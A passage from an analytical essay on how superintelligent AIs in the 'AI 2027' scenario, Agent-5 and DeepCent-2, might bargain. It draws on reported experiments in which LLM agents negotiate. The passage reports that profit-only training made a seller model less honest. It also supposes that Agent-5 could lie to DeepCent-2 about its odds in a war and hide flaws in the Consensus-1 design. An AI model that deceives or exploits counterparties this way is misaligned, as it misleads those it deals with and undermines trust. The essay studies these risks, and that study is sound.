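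The newest models tested are much closer to the rational players in the theory. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, paired Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and also had Sol play itself. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but not to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller will still do better to accept than refuse. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the product.

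A contract can solve the problem by giving the buyer the option to buy at $15,000, but only if the buyer can't ignore the option and make a lower offer. But in an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, 67% of human sellers invested even when the contract allowed lower offers, compared with 42% with no contract. The AI sellers never invested when the contract allowed lower offers and always invested when it didn't, in 288 games of each kind. Removing the instruction to maximise profit didn't change this. In the version with these prices, when the researchers asked the AI buyers what they would pay for a product that the seller had already adapted, none offered more than $1,000.

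Unlike most human players, these models used all the leverage they had, so the formulas may describe advanced AIs better than they describe people. But the researchers gave the models exact payoffs in a short game, whereas two AIs facing a war would have to estimate theirs. The comparison with the models that ignored leverage in 2025 is also imperfect, because those models negotiated in free conversation.

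Replacing the chips in AI 2027 poses a similar problem, because once one AI had given up its chips, its rival could offer it much less. The experiment suggests that AIs would expect this and refuse to give up their chips first unless something prevented later changes to the terms, as Consensus-1 and the matched pace of replacement are meant to do.

### Could Agent-5 outwit DeepCent-2?

In the standard example, a more skilled negotiator could take at most ten percentage points from DeepCent-2, but that limit assumes each side knows what its alternative is worth and never accepts less. Less capable language models often break this assumption. Liang and Xu instructed every model to reject any deal that would lose it money. At least one side took such a deal in 19.2% of the negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% of those between mid-level models and none of those between the best. GPT-4o-mini,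 which answers without a reasoning stage, did so in 36% of its negotiations.

Those models were negotiating with copies of themselves, so they lost money by miscalculating, not by being tricked. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, the buyer lost money to a stronger opponent. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as a seller, then had it negotiate with an untrained copy. After one kind of training, the average price was above the most that the buyer should have paid. The training rewarded only profit, but it also made the seller less honest.

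A weak negotiator can also waste an advantage. In another test by Yao and colleagues, a model chose how much to invest and then named its price to a simple program. The two frontier models made the best possible choice every time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, lost about 65% of what it could have earned, mostly by offering far more than the program would have accepted, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost about 23%. When the researchers explained how the program would react, the losses fell to about 27% and 4%.

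These results look more like a threshold effect than a steady penalty for being weaker. Once a model can reliably work out what a deal is worth to it, a more capable opponent can take more of the surplus but has trouble pushing it into a loss. DeepCent-2 is at least mildly superhuman by early 2028, so it would be well past the threshold for trading rice.

A war between superintelligences is much harder to value, though. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, buyers accepted losing deals in 5.1% of cases and sellers in 1.4%, probably because sellers only had to compare the payment with a known cost, while buyers had to estimate their revenue from uncertain demand. DeepCent-2 is in the buyer's position because it has to estimate its odds against weapons that Agent-5 designed and may have hidden.

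If Agent-5 convinced DeepCent-2 that its odds of winning were 5% instead of 1/6, DeepCent-2 would value war at 0.04, and the Nash split would give it 0.14. It would lose about nine percentage points, nearly as much as the most that bargaining skill could take from it within the true range. Agent-5 could then also use its skill to push the share towards 0.04. DeepCent-2 might never find out, as most people in Anthropic's market didn't.

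DeepCent-2 has some defences. It knows that Agent-5 would lie about its strength, so it can ignore any claim that it can't check, though it might then demand too much and end up in a war. It could also settle on a minimum share before the talks and refuse anything lower, which takes no cleverness during the talks but carries the risks of a commitment race. And it could insist on a simple deal, such as a fixed fraction of all resources, because complicated terms give the more capable side more places to hide an advantage.

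The design of Consensus-1 is harder to keep simple, and setting a minimum beforehand would not protect DeepCent-2 from a hidden flaw in that design. None of the experiments tests this, since the researchers fixed the rules and enforced the deals themselves. The danger is greater in the race ending than in the slowdown ending, where the smaller gap between the AIs would make it much harder for Safer-4 to fool DeepCent-2.

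The Chinese side still has a place in the utopia of 2035, so Agent-5 evidently didn't cheat its partner out of everything. AI 2027 doesn't explain whether Agent-5 couldn't or chose not to.
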